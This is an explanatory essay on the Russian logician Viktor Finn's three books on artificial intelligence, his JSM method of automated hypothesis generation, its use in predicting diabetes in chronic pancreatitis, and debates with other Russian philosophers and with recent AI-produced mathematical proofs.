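# Viktor Finn's books on artificial intelligence: method, philosophy and society

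## Who is Viktor Finn, and which books set out his views?

Viktor Konstantinovich Finn (born 15 July 1933) is a Russian logician who works on artificial intelligence (AI). He created the JSM method, in which a computer forms hypotheses from stored facts and tests them. JSM stands for John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher whose ideas about induction Finn took up. Finn also treats AI as a philosophical subject in three books, published in 2001, 2011 and 2021. They discuss how people get from known facts to new knowledge, and what happens in the humanities and in society once machines can do part of that work.

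### Career

Finn was already in his middle fifties when he took his doctorate of technical sciences, the higher of the two Russian research degrees, in 1990. His speciality was the theoretical foundations of informatics, according to *Finn, Viktor Konstantinovich*, a profile on Math-Net.Ru, the mathematics portal of the Steklov Institute in Moscow. He had been publishing on logic for years by then. *Victor K. Finn*, a short bibliography on the philosophy portal Philosophie.ch, lists a 1982 paper on many-valued logics that he wrote in English with three co-authors.

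A shorter version of the Moscow profile, Math-Net.Ru's *Finn Viktor Konstantinovich*, lists four institutions where he has worked, two of which matter for the books. VINITI, the All-Russian Institute for Scientific and Technical Information, is the body of the Academy of Sciences that collects and abstracts scientific literature. The Russian State University for the Humanities (RSUH) is a less likely place for AI research, and it probably explains why Finn pays attention to sociology and history. The university's Centre for Cognitive Programs and Technologies credits the two institutions jointly with the JSM method, and Finn with founding the method.

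In January 2021 Finn headed the RSUH department of intelligent systems in the humanities. He held that post when he gave the interview that Morozov (2021) published in a popular science magazine as *Усилители умственных способностей человека* (Amplifiers of Human Mental Abilities). The most recent paper on his Math-Net.Ru profile dates from 2022, the year he turned 89. In it, he and three colleagues describe a system that predicts whether a computed tomography scan is worth doing. An earlier paper on the same list concerns the risk of diabetes in patients with chronic pancreatitis. So besides writing philosophy, Finn builds working programs and tests them on hospital data.

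### Four kinds of inference

Finn's books are about epistemology as much as computing. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what counts as knowledge and how people acquire it. Finn wants to base AI on what he calls exact epistemology, a formal theory of how new knowledge arises. The theory uses several kinds of inference, each of which can be illustrated with the example of a man with an allergy.

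In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, but it adds nothing beyond what they already contain. For example, if all shellfish make a man ill and his soup contains crab, the soup will make him ill.

Induction goes from particular cases to a general statement. Before the man knew about his allergy, he got a rash on four evenings, each time after eating prawns. He concluded that prawns gave him a rash. He may have been wrong, since the prawns always came in the same marinade, and eating them with a different sauce on a fifth evening could have shown that the marinade was to blame.

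Analogy means applying a finding from one case to a similar one. The man has never eaten crab, but crabs are shellfish, like prawns, so he expects crab to give him a rash too. Whether he is right depends on whether that similarity is relevant to the rash.

Abduction means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the known facts. For example, a man who gets a rash from prawns might get one after eating plain vegetable soup. Prawn stock would explain the rash, so he supposes that the cook used it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this kind of inference its modern name, and Finn's method draws on Peirce for abduction and on Mill for induction.

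Finn calls reasoning plausible when its conclusion goes beyond the premises and may be false even though they are true. All the reasoning in the allergy story after the first soup is plausible in this sense. V. N. Vagin and colleagues also use the term in a Russian university textbook, where they contrast "reliable" deductive inference with "plausible" inductive and abductive inference. Центральная научная библиотека ИНЦ СО РАН, the Academy's research library in Irkutsk, lists the textbook in *Искусственный интеллект*, the catalogue of its exhibition on AI.

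Finn is interested almost entirely in plausible reasoning. He told Morozov that human thinking can't be reduced to proving theorems, because people who make decisions or do research also propose hypotheses, use analogies and look for explanations. He added that no universal mathematics for imitating such reasoning exists yet.

### Rules and neural networks

There are two main ways to build an AI program, such as a junk mail filter. In one, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as that a message from an unknown sender that promises money is junk. The program applies the rules step by step, and anyone can look up which rule caught a given message. Much early AI worked this way. Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics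 from logic. Expert systems came later, using rules that engineers took down from doctors and other specialists.

The alternative is to train a neural network, a large collection of simple computing units with numerical weights on the connections between them. The programmer gives it thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to make the network's answers more accurate. Nobody writes down what makes a message junk. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, and a person cannot simply read it off. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks.

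Finn's programs combine features of programs that follow rules and programs that learn. Like rule-based programs, they contain general statements in a logical language that people can read, but experts need not supply all of those statements. The program starts from a fact base of stored observations, works out new general statements, and adds them to its knowledge base. Finn reserves the phrase "intelligent system" for a program that reasons from facts and knowledge to new knowledge in this way. The annotation to his 2011 book presents the JSM method as a method of machine learning.

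In the interview with Morozov, Finn called neural networks a powerful instrument with very useful practical results, but he denied that they have the main abilities of an intellect.

### *Intelligent Systems and Society* (2001)

*Intellektual'nye sistemy i obshchestvo*, to give the book its Russian title, came out in Moscow under the RSUH name. It has 310 pages and had a print run of 1,000 copies. The book collects articles that Finn had already published, so readers who want to date an idea in it need to check the original article.

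According to the annotation that the Irkutsk library prints, the articles concern the logic and architecture of intelligent systems. The annotation then mentions their use in the humanities, with sociology as the example, and the social consequences of that use. Society seems to get a smaller share of the book than the title suggests. The librarians nevertheless put the book in the philosophy and humanities section of their exhibition, and the annotation describes the use of logic and AI in the humanities as one of the most important problems of modern philosophy.

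The Moscow publisher KomKniga later published its own edition, which should be dated 2007, as in Finn's references. Finn cites a passage on pages 286 to 321 of that edition, but the 2001 volume ends before page 321. Either KomKniga reset the text or Finn added to it, so page numbers from one edition cannot be used for the other.

### *Artificial Intelligence: Methodology, Applications, Philosophy* (2011)

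*Iskusstvennyi intellekt: metodologiya, primeneniya, filosofiya* is the book to consult on Finn's method. KRASAND, also in Moscow, published the 447-page book in 2011 under the name of VINITI. Its scientific editor was M. A. Mikheenkova, who has written with Finn on sociology. According to the annotation, the book systematically covers intelligent systems that use the JSM method, with applications in the life sciences and the study of social behaviour. The annotation also claims a partial solution, for AI systems, to the problem of induction, which is the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones.

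Part II is about AI and the humanities, and Part III is about the philosophical problems of AI. Finn also cites a 2018 KRASAND edition, in which pages 232 to 239 are in the second chapter of Part III. If that edition is about as long as the first, Part III begins near the middle of the book.

The 2018 edition also contains "Toward Structural Cognitology", an essay on consciousness that Finn first published in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) in 2009. So this book too includes earlier articles, although the annotation makes it sound systematic.

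An entry in the Irkutsk catalogue lists the book as a translation of an English work with the same title. The cataloguer appears to have misread the parallel English title that Russian publishers often print, and there is no other sign of an English original.

The 2011 book builds on two Russian-language collections from 2009. Finn was general editor of the 526-page *Automatic Generation of Hypotheses in Intelligent Systems*, which collects results from pharmacology, biochemistry, medical diagnosis, sociology, history, forensic science and robotics. O. M. Anshakov edited a 430-page companion volume on the logical and epistemological foundations of the method.

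### *Intelligence, Information Society, Humanitarian Knowledge and Education* (2021)

LENAND published Finn's third book, which is 472 pages long, in Moscow in 2021. "Humanitarian" here refers to the humanities, not aid work. *Gumanitarnoe znanie* is the ordinary Russian term for knowledge in the humanities, and it commonly includes social sciences such as sociology.

A bookseller's description of *Интеллект, информационное общество, гуманитарное знание и образование* first presents exact epistemology as the foundation of AI, then the JSM method as the means of applying the theory. The other subjects are the understanding of texts, argumentation, the education of humanities students in an information society, and the uses of AI in various fields. The annotations to the two older books do not contain the phrase "exact epistemology", but they are only a few lines long and leave out most of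 each book, so the omission doesn't show when the idea arose.

The method is called the "JSM method of automatic generation of hypotheses" in the 2011 annotation and the "JSM method of automated research support" in the description of the 2021 book. The older name belongs to the first version of the method. The newer name suggests a smaller role for the machine, which supports research that people carry out.

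Morozov opened his interview by objecting to Finn's view in the book that researchers should work out what natural intelligence is before they build an artificial one. Physicists still argue about the nature of gravity, he said, yet Newton's law works, and AI systems already work without a theory of intelligence. Finn replied that physics has the mathematics it needs, whereas nobody has a universal mathematics of human reasoning. Without a theory of intelligence, he said, existing techniques will spread and improve but produce nothing fundamentally new. This answers only half of the objection, because neural networks also have a mathematics, that of statistics and optimisation, and engineers can achieve a lot with it. Finn wants a mathematics of reasoning, so his argument will persuade only people who already agree that AI should be about reasoning.

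Tarasov (2021), of the Bauman Moscow State Technical University, reviews the book at length in *Philosophy of artificial intelligence, system of cognitive sciences* and stresses the role of Finn's logics in the problem of understanding. Ordinary logic has two values, true and false, but Finn uses a three-valued logic and, for argumentation, four-valued logics. Tarasov also discusses some of the book's theses on education, and he agrees with Finn that the humanities and engineering both need plausible reasoning, above all the JSM method. He writes as an ally, in a journal where Finn has often published, so the review is more useful as a guide to the book than as a critical assessment.

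### Reading Finn in English

None of the three books has a known English translation. Math-Net.Ru lists twelve of Finn's articles, and nine of those have an English version, usually published a year or more after the Russian one. The table lists the texts most directly relevant to the books.

| Text | First published | In English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plausible inferences and plausible reasoning" | 1988 | 1991 | Kinds of inference |
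| "On a logical construction of the JSM-method of automated hypothesis generation" (with Anshakov and Skvortsov) | 1991 | 1991 | Logic of the method |
| "Toward Structural Cognitology" | 2009 | 2009 | Consciousness and AI |
| "J.S. Mill's inductive methods in artificial intelligence systems", Parts I and II | 2010 | 2011 and 2012 | Induction |
| "Plausible Reasoning for the Problems of Cognitive Sociology" (with Mikheenkova) | 2011 | 2011 | Sociology |

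Finn's *Toward Structural Cognitology* (2009), published in English in the *Russian Journal of Communication*, is the closest thing to a translated chapter of his books, because the 2018 edition includes the essay in Russian. A long 2020 article on exact epistemology, the main subject of the 2021 book, is also available in English. The interview with Morozov is only in Russian, as is Tarasov's review except for its abstract. Math-Net.Ru lists no translation of Finn's 2008 paper with Yu. M. Arskii on the principles of constructing intelligent systems.

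Variant spellings can make Finn's work harder to find. His name appears in English as Viktor, Victor and V. K., and his method as both JSM and DSM, because the Russian form of Mill's first name, Dzhon, begins with a D. The translations can also be hard to follow. One calls the premises of an inference "parcels", because the Russian word *posylka* means both.

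## What does Finn mean by intelligence, and how does his method produce knowledge?

Finn uses "artificial intelligence" to mean a field of research and its applications, and he objects when people use it to mean a product. He told Morozov in 2021 that he laughs when the heads of machine-intelligence laboratories say they are applying AI. He thinks they are applying particular procedures, some of which have nothing to do with the field. He compared their claim to thinking that mathematics is at work inside a cash register.

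Finn takes the subject of AI to be what an intellect does when it produces knowledge. He doesn't think the brain can be the subject, because he believes that present-day science cannot explain how nerve tissue gives rise to knowledge. Researchers can still study what the intellect does without that explanation.

### AI systems and intelligent systems

Finn defines an AI system as any computer system that uses known AI tools, such as neural networks or decision trees (which sort cases through a series of tests). An intelligent system must also produce new knowledge by reasoning.

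Morozov suggested that a robot could be called intelligent if it noticed that its battery was low, found a socket and charged itself. Finn disagreed, arguing that such a robot recognises a state and reacts to it, so it contains an AI system but not an intelligent one. He did allow for degrees of intelligence, depending on how many of the basic abilities a robot has.

The distinction between AI systems and intelligent systems depends on how a program gets its results, not on how good they are. A small program that reached a mediocre hypothesis by reasoning would be an intelligent system, while a neural network that found tumours more reliably than any radiologist would still be an AI system.

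### Theoretical intelligence

In the interview, Finn distinguished four kinds of intelligence. Theoretical intelligence produces new knowledge, and he connected it with what the psychologist Max Wertheimer called productive thinking. Common-sense intelligence serves everyday life and is in some ways harder to describe. Pathological intelligence matters to psychiatrists, who need to know how an ideal intellect goes wrong. Finn doubts that anyone can automate the fourth kind, artistic intelligence.

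His theory deals mainly with theoretical intelligence, which is an idealised set of abilities and does not describe any actual person. Following Kant, he divides it into understanding, which draws conclusions, and reason, which forms concepts and principles. He assigned eight abilities to understanding:

- finding what is essential in the data
- choosing premises that are relevant to the purpose of the reasoning
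- reasoning from those premises
- combining different cognitive procedures
- explaining
- giving arguments when making a decision
- curiosity
- learning

Reason formulates principles and theories, generalises, and turns vague ideas into concepts. Finn wants machines to do the work of understanding but only to support reason, because he thinks some of what reason does resists formalisation.

Finn gave Morozov no test for deciding what belongs on his list of abilities. The list omits recognition, which he called an intellectual ability later in the same conversation, and includes curiosity, though it is hard to say what a program would have to do to count as curious. Several of the other abilities correspond to steps in the JSM method, so the list works better as a specification for Finn's kind of program than as a general theory of intelligence.

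### Exact epistemology

By 2020 Finn was describing exact epistemology as a way to acquire knowledge through heuristics, which are procedures for making discoveries that may not succeed. These heuristics use an ordered set of strategies for plausible reasoning. A program applies the strategies to a growing series of fact bases and looks for regularities.

Finn's 1988 article "Plausible inferences and plausible reasoning" presents some of the principles behind the theory. He starts from fields where information is incomplete, such as medicine and sociology, in which the known general statements never describe the whole field and new facts keep arriving. Finn represents this situation with what he calls a quasi-axiomatic theory, which consists of an incomplete set of axioms, an open set of facts, and rules for both deductive and plausible inference.

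He then takes two principles from Francis Bacon and Mill. Researchers need counterexamples as well as examples, and they must assume that nature is uniform, so that a similarity in the structure of objects points to a real dependence. Finn adds that frequency alone is not enough to support a hypothesis, because two features may occur together many times without being related.

Finn takes the idea of a falsifier, a condition that would make a statement false, from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation. A plausible conclusion has no known falsifier, but one may still be found. In his later work, Finn distinguishes predictions, which researchers can compare directly with the facts, from hypotheses about causes, which they can judge only indirectly.

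### The JSM method step by step

The method dates from the late 1970s. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes it as an attempt to put induction into purely deductive form, and so to justify induction at least in part. The program chooses hypotheses deductively, in that the facts and the rules strictly determine which ones it may put forward, but this doesn't guarantee that those hypotheses are true.

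People first have to describe each case as a set of features and record whether it has the property under study. The method uses four marks: true, false, contradictory (evidence on both sides) and undetermined. The program then follows these steps.

**Induction.** The program compares the cases that have the property and picks out the features they share, which is Mill's method of agreement. In Finn's 1988 article, three objects have the same two properties, and the only parts they all share are d1 and d2. The program therefore proposes d1 and d2 together as a candidate cause. It does the same with the cases that lack the property, to find causes of its absence. In the strict version, it rejects any candidate that also occurs in a case of the opposite kind.

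In the **analogy** step, the program applies these causes to the undetermined cases. According to *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (2021), a new case counts as positive if it contains a cause of the property and no cause of its absence, and as negative if the reverse holds. A case that contains causes of both kinds is contradictory, and a case that contains neither stays undetermined.

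**Abduction.** The program checks whether its hypotheses explain the facts it started from. It calculates what share of the positive cases contain a cause of the property, and what share of the negative cases contain a cause of its absence. It accepts the hypotheses if the shares reach a threshold the researchers chose. In 1988, Finn used "abduction" to mean any plausible inference from particular cases to particular cases, including analogy and even the method of agreement.

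**Enlarging the fact base.** Researchers add new cases and run the whole procedure again. In *The Heuristics of Detection of Empirical Regularities by JSM Reasoning*, Finn and Shesternikova (2018) call this stage JSM research, to distinguish it from reasoning within a single fact base. They look for hypotheses that still hold after each enlargement, which they call empirical regularities.

### A worked example

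The following illustration is not from Finn's works and uses letters for features. It follows the strict rule, under which a cause may not occur in an opposite case, and a candidate must be the common part of at least two cases.

Two cases have the property: {a,b,c} and {a,b,d}. They share {a,b}. Two cases lack it: {a,c,e} and {c,d,e}. They share {c,e}. Neither negative case contains both a and b, and neither positive case contains both c and e, so both candidates pass. The program can now deal with four new cases:

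| New case | Causes it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b,e} | {a,b} | Predicted to have the property |
| {c,e,f} | {c,e} | Predicted to lack it |
| {a,b,c,e} | {a,b} and {c,e} | Contradictory |
| {a,d,f} | Neither | Undetermined |

The abductive check succeeds completely, because each of the four original cases contains the appropriate cause.

Suppose researchers then add {d,f} as a case with the property. It shares only d with {a,b,d} and nothing with {a,b,c}. The program therefore tests {d} as a second cause, but {c,d,e} contains d and lacks the property, so the rule excludes {d}. The new case has no explanation, and coverage falls from four out of four to four out of five, or to two out of three among the positive cases alone. The researchers now know that their description of the cases is missing something, or that the property has a cause they have not yet seen twice.

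### When the method applies

Shesternikova (2016), a programmer who studied at Finn's university, lists four conditions in *О применении интеллектуальной системы прогнозирования развития диабета у больных хроническим панкреатитом* (On the Use of an Intelligent System for Predicting Diabetes in Patients with Chronic Pancreatitis):

1. Researchers can define the similarity of cases formally.
2. The fact base contains both positive and negative cases.
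3. The facts contain causal dependencies for both kinds of case.
4. Some regularities persist as the fact base grows.

Researchers can easily check the second condition before starting, and they can meet the first by finding a suitable way to describe the cases. To know that the other two hold, they would already have to know a good deal about the causes, so in practice they have to assume these conditions and test the resulting hypotheses.

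In his 1988 article, Finn recommends plausible inference for fields with well-structured data and little formal theory, such as biochemistry, pharmacology, medicine, sociology and geology. His university's Centre for Cognitive Programs and Technologies mentions an experimental system that forecasts the life expectancy of patients with melanoma.

### Predicting diabetes

The best-documented medical application concerns chronic pancreatitis, a lasting inflammation of the pancreas. The pancreas makes insulin, so damage to it can lead to pancreatogenic, or type 3c, diabetes. In *Intelligent system for diabetes prediction in patients with chronic pancreatitis* (Shesternikova, Agafonov and colleagues, 2016), Finn and his four co-authors used a JSM system to predict which patients would develop diabetes. They say they were the first to apply the automated research support version of the method to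 a series of expanding fact bases, and they recommend the system as a tool for evidence-based medicine.

Shesternikova gives the figures in her own article. The records came from a gastroenterology institute in Moscow, and experts helped turn each one into a form with about forty entries, including age, alcohol use, blood sugar and hormone levels. She enlarged the fact base twice:

| Fact base | With pancreatogenic diabetes | Without it | Total |
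|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | 61 | 81 |
| After the first enlargement | 33 | 90 | 123 |
| After the second enlargement | 38 | 115 | 153 |

Her text gives the last total as 155, but the two groups add up to 153. At each stage the program also had to predict the diagnoses of the same ten patients, four of whom had pancreatogenic diabetes.

Shesternikova compared sixteen strategies, which differed in their rules of induction. The two best got eight of the ten patients right and returned "contradictory" for the other two. Both applied the ban on counterexamples to the causes of diabetes and to the causes of its absence. The four strategies with no such ban got one patient right and returned "contradictory" for the other nine. The other ten strategies got between four and six right.

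The results also show that the abductive check can prove little. On the largest fact base, the simplest strategy, which looks only for shared features, explained every patient, while the two best strategies explained 97% of the patients with pancreatogenic diabetes and 90% of the others. The simplest strategy explained more because its supposed causes were so common that every patient with pancreatogenic diabetes also had a supposed cause of not having it.

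Eight correct predictions out of ten are weak evidence that the system works. A doctor who said "no" every time would have been right for six of the ten patients. Shesternikova also chose the best of her sixteen strategies by their results on these same patients, so a fair test would need new patients. For comparison, *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for Diabetes in Chronic Pancreatitis* reports a statistical study of 645 people with chronic pancreatitis, 276 of whom had diabetes.

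Shesternikova then repeated the experiment without the patients who had other kinds of diabetes. They had been in the negative group, and she regarded them as "noise". The largest fact base now had 138 patients. The best strategies still got eight right, and two others improved from six to seven. Removing negative cases cannot explain why the number of positive cases rose by one in each fact base.

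Medical experts rated the hypotheses from 1 (makes no sense) to 4 (most convincing). One hypothesis rated 4 linked diabetes to a shortage of digestive enzymes combined with certain levels of somatostatin and C-peptide. The only hypothesis rated 1 disappeared when Shesternikova removed the "noise". These ratings are better evidence for the method than the ten predictions, because doctors can read a hypothesis and say what is wrong with it.

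Shesternikova, Finn and colleagues (2023) later applied a more general version of the method to the same disease in *Application of the JSM Method of Automated Research Support to Predict Diabetes*. The same four authors also had experts rate the regularities behind their computed tomography system (Shesternikova, Finn and colleagues, 2023).

### Where the method is weakest

The program can find only the similarities that its users' descriptions of the cases allow. In the diabetes study, one range for somatostatin ran from 0.02 to 0.42. The program treated patients at the two ends of this range as alike, but treated a patient just above 0.42 as different from both. If the doctors had set the ranges differently, the program might have found other causes.

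Finn accepts that this work has to come first. He told Morozov that researchers must learn how to represent knowledge in each field before they can formalise reasoning about it. This is sensible advice, but it means that people still do much of what he lists as the first ability of intelligence, finding what is essential in the data. They decide which forty or so facts about a patient might matter before the program starts.

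Under the strict rule, one wrong entry in the fact base can make the program reject a good hypothesis. Suppose that in the worked example a clerk enters {a,b,f} as a negative case, although it has the property. The candidate {a,b} now occurs in an apparently negative case, so the program drops it, and both of the original positive cases lose their explanation. Adding more facts does not help, because the wrong entry remains. With a statistical method, one such error would usually lower the estimate only a little.

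Researchers can choose a strategy without the ban, but in the diabetes study those strategies did worst. In *A New Variant of the Generalized JSM-Method for Automatic Support*, Finn and Shesternikova (2017) instead add "brakes", features that stop a cause from having its effect. In the worked example, {d} could then still be a cause, with c or e as the brake in {c,d,e}. Such cases are common in medicine. For example, a vaccinated person can be exposed to a virus and stay well. But brakes also make hypotheses harder to refute. Almost any counterexample contains some feature that could be called a brake, so researchers need separate evidence that the brake is real.

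**Shared features and causes.** Cases may share a feature that has no effect on the outcome. For example, the same range of somatostatin appears in top-rated hypotheses about the causes of both diabetes and its absence, so it can hardly explain why some cases have diabetes and others don't. The program includes this range because it keeps every feature that a group of cases shares.

A harder problem is that two top-rated explanations for the absence of diabetes include a blood sugar reading between 4.5 and 6.5 millimoles per litre, which is roughly normal. Doctors diagnose diabetes by high blood sugar, so a normal reading is a sign that a patient doesn't have the disease, not the reason why. A program that uses such readings may be recognising diabetes that already exists, which is easier than predicting it.

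Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that groups objects by their shared attributes, can describe the basic method without mentioning causes. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* treats the JSM method simply as a way to learn rules that assign objects to classes. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* mentions that researchers have used the method to date birch-bark documents from medieval Novgorod. The shapes of the letters may reveal the century in which a document was written, though they don't cause its date.

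By 2020 Finn was rejecting this view of his method, arguing that formal concepts belong to classification and can at most help prepare data for the search for causes. But in its simplest version the program makes the same comparisons under either description, so the comparisons alone are not enough to establish that it has found a cause. Finn's additional safeguards (counterexamples, the abductive check, larger fact bases and expert judgement) remove many accidental similarities, but a reliable symptom can pass all of them. To tell such a symptom from a cause, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the outcome changed too, or know enough about the disease to rule the symptom out as a cause.

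## What does Finn say machines can and cannot do, and does it hold up?

Finn's division of labour, in which machines do the work of understanding and people the work of reason, rests on an argument that he set out in his 2021 interview with Morozov:

1. People have three kinds of knowledge: declarative, procedural and conceptual.
2. Understanding works with declarative and procedural knowledge. Reason produces conceptual knowledge, by formulating principles and turning vague ideas into concepts.
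3. Nobody can model the birth of a concept from a vague idea without an interactive mode, in which a person takes part.
4. Nobody can formalise intention, intuition, initiative, imagination or reflection.
5. The main product of AI is therefore a partner human-machine system, which carries out the work of understanding and only supports reason.

Finn gave Morozov no examples of the three kinds of knowledge, but heat can illustrate them. Knowing that water boils at 100 °C at sea level is declarative knowledge, and knowing how to take a temperature is procedural knowledge. Conceptual knowledge includes the concept of temperature itself. People once had a vague idea of heat that covered both how hot a body is and how much heat it takes to warm it. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated the two around 1760, a step that Finn's account would attribute to reason.

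Finn borrows Kant's terms but changes the division. Kant included a further faculty, which Finn calls contemplation and leaves out of theoretical intelligence. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant also made understanding the source of concepts, and had reason link inferences and look for the principles behind them. Finn instead assigns inference to understanding and concepts to reason. He may have good grounds for this, but he can't cite Kant as support.

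It is hard to say when Finn arrived at his 2021 argument. By 2020 he was using the phrase "partner man-machine system", which he credits to Tomasz Gergei. The abstract of his 2009 essay "Toward Structural Cognitology" describes AI as a proving ground for ways of imitating rationality and productive thinking, and proposes looking at the asymmetry of brain activity from the point of view of AI. That interest is related, but it doesn't show that he already held the argument in 2009.

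### Formalising an ability and building it

The fourth premise supports the conclusion only if machines are limited to what people have already formalised. Finn more or less said this when he told Morozov that people who don't understand the nature of intellectual activity cannot create systems that imitate or strengthen it.

Finn's own view of neural networks contradicts this. He counts recognition as an intellectual ability and grants that networks have it. Trained networks recognise faces, though nobody can write down the rules by which people do so. So machines gained at least one intellectual ability before anyone had a theory of it.

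Finn could reply that a trained network is a formal object, since it consists of numbers and arithmetic. But if that counts as formalising recognition, then training can formalise abilities that nobody understands. Finn would then have to explain why training could never formalise intuition or imagination, and he gave Morozov no such explanation.

The third premise is more modest because it allows a machine to help form a concept as long as a person is also involved. This makes the premise easier to defend and much harder to refute.

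### Results without explanations

Morozov objected that auction houses already sell pictures made by AI, and that even professional musicians can no longer tell some machine-made music from the work of human composers. He argued that there is a product even without formulas. Finn answered that this was imitation and brought nobody closer to solving the mystery of creativity.

He said the same of Go, which many people consider the hardest logical board game. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strong players 5–0. According to Finn, its makers had taken in a huge amount of information and built a model, but had not found a law that explains how a solution arises.

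The first complaint, that the program imitates people, no longer holds. AlphaGo did begin by learning from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned only by playing against itself and beat an earlier version 100–0. The second complaint still stands, because a set of network weights isn't a law of how good moves arise. But it concerns what researchers learn from the program, not how well the program can play.

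Finn shifts between these two questions throughout the interview. He wants AI to explain the intellect, so a program that only performs well disappoints him. This aim helps explain his remarks on the four kinds of intelligence, where he asks how researchers could describe each one. He says they should begin with the main features of theoretical intelligence. To describe common-sense intelligence, they could either simplify the theoretical kind and give it a simple fact base, or run experiments on how different classes of people behave. He hopes that describing pathological intelligence would lead to models of psychiatric illnesses. He thinks science has to give up only on artistic intelligence, though he still sees a challenge there for psychologists.

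Finn does not expect help from brain research. Morozov mentioned the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, who had said that his group was close to a complete model of the brain by 2024, and that full AI would then become possible. Finn, who had heard Anokhin lecture and had argued with him, replied that present-day science lacks the language to explain how the brain produces knowledge. Anokhin (2021), in *Когнитом* (Cognitome), concedes that neuroscience does not yet explain mind and consciousness satisfactorily, despite an enormous number of facts. His "yet" suggests that he expects an explanation, which Finn doubts. Finn's claim that science lacks the language for one is stronger, and the lack of an explanation so far doesn't prove it. Not much in AI depends on who is right, since AlphaGo's makers did not need a model of the brain.

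Finn is more hopeful about robots than his argument suggests. He told Morozov that a robot containing a complete intelligent system would be a great achievement for humanity. By 2020 he described such a robot as an intelligent system with sensors and mechanical parts added. Since Finn's intelligent systems do the work of understanding, even this robot would presumably need a person for the work of reason.

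### The verdict on neural networks

Finn told Morozov that neural networks extend human abilities but have only two intellectual abilities of their own, recognition and learning. (In 2020 he had listed the two abilities of machine learning as recognition and classification.) Neural networks work by examining large amounts of data. He said they don't help people find the cause of a phenomenon or turn a vague idea into a concept. He also predicted that technology without a theory of intelligence will bring nothing qualitatively new.

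The point about causes has some force. A network that learns from hospital records may pick up a symptom as readily as a cause, because either helps it predict the disease. But the JSM method also relies on records without any experiment, so it has the same weakness, as the normal blood sugar readings in the diabetes study showed.

Finn's own method doesn't form concepts either. A JSM program combines features that people have already defined. Given records of bodies warming and cooling, with temperature as the only measure of heat, it could find conditions that go with a quick rise in temperature, but it could not introduce heat as a separate quantity, as Black did. Finn would probably accept this, because he gives that task to the person in the partner system. But he can't then use neural networks' lack of concepts to rank his own programs above them.

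### Dubrovsky, Efimov and Kovalev

Several Russian philosophers share Finn's dissatisfaction with AI that performs well and explains little, but they draw different boundaries for machines.

David Dubrovsky, of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, is the most sympathetic to Finn. In *The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence and the problem of consciousness*, Dubrovsky (2021) names Finn among those who treat natural intelligence as the main source for the next stage of AI, and calls JSM research promising in several respects. He also agrees that existing narrow systems handle causes badly.

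Finn and Dubrovsky disagree about consciousness. Finn lists reflection among the things that nobody can formalise. Dubrovsky thinks that philosophers can analyse how a person's awareness of an object goes together with awareness of himself, and that engineers could then build working counterparts of this ability. He says this is possible in theory if someone first describes those counterparts adequately, but admits that engineers don't yet have the technical means. He has also proposed a solution to the mind-brain problem, which Finn thinks present science cannot solve. Dubrovsky's aims are more ambitious than Finn's, but he has produced less, since Finn has working programs.

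Finn aims another group of claims at Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Finn effectively rejected this sort of test in his reply about machine-made music, where he was unmoved that the musicians could not tell the difference.

In 2019 Finn wrote an article with Albert Efimov and A. Yu. Alekseev on whether the future of AI lies with a Turing or a "post-Turing" methodology. Efimov developed the post-Turing approach in his dissertation, *Философско-методологические основы посттьюринговой интеллектуальной робототехники* (Philosophical and Methodological Foundations of Post-Turing Intelligent Robotics, 2020). He objects to what he calls the Turing wall, the strict separation of human and machine in Turing's game. He wants researchers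 to get humans and machines to collaborate instead of comparing them, which is close to Finn's partner system. But he also thinks that Turing's followers exaggerate the role of symbols in thought. His English article *Post-Turing Methodology* (2020) traces the wall to Turing's decision to restrict thinking to symbolic systems and leave out the physical world. This criticism is awkward for Finn, who is a logician, and co-writing the 2019 article does not show that he accepts it.

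Maksim Kovalev, at Moscow State University, is more critical of Finn's method. In *Роль символьных методов в задачах общего искусственного интеллекта* (The Role of Symbolic Methods in Problems of General Artificial Intelligence), Kovalev (2024) groups the JSM method with other symbolic methods that learn by induction. Kovalev sees a deeper problem with these methods than the usual criticism that they need good training examples. The difficulty, in his view, is producing new knowledge when the necessary examples of properties, concepts and typical rules are missing. A scientist with a vague idea often lacks such examples.

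Kovalev nevertheless reaches a conclusion much like Finn's. He argues that an AI system must get its first knowledge from people, and quotes the computer scientist Jean-Louis Laurière, who thought it pointless to discuss learning from nothing. Kovalev therefore favours hybrid human-machine systems and holds that AI remains a tool. He doubts that neural networks alone could be creative.

### The proofs of 2026

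Two results from the autumn of 2026 challenge these views. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For many problems of finding the best arrangement, computer scientists know a quick method that comes reasonably close to the best answer. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. He also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

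On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

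This refutes Finn's claim that neural networks can only recognise and learn. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires choosing premises that suit the purpose, reasoning from them and combining different procedures, all of which Finn lists among the abilities of understanding.

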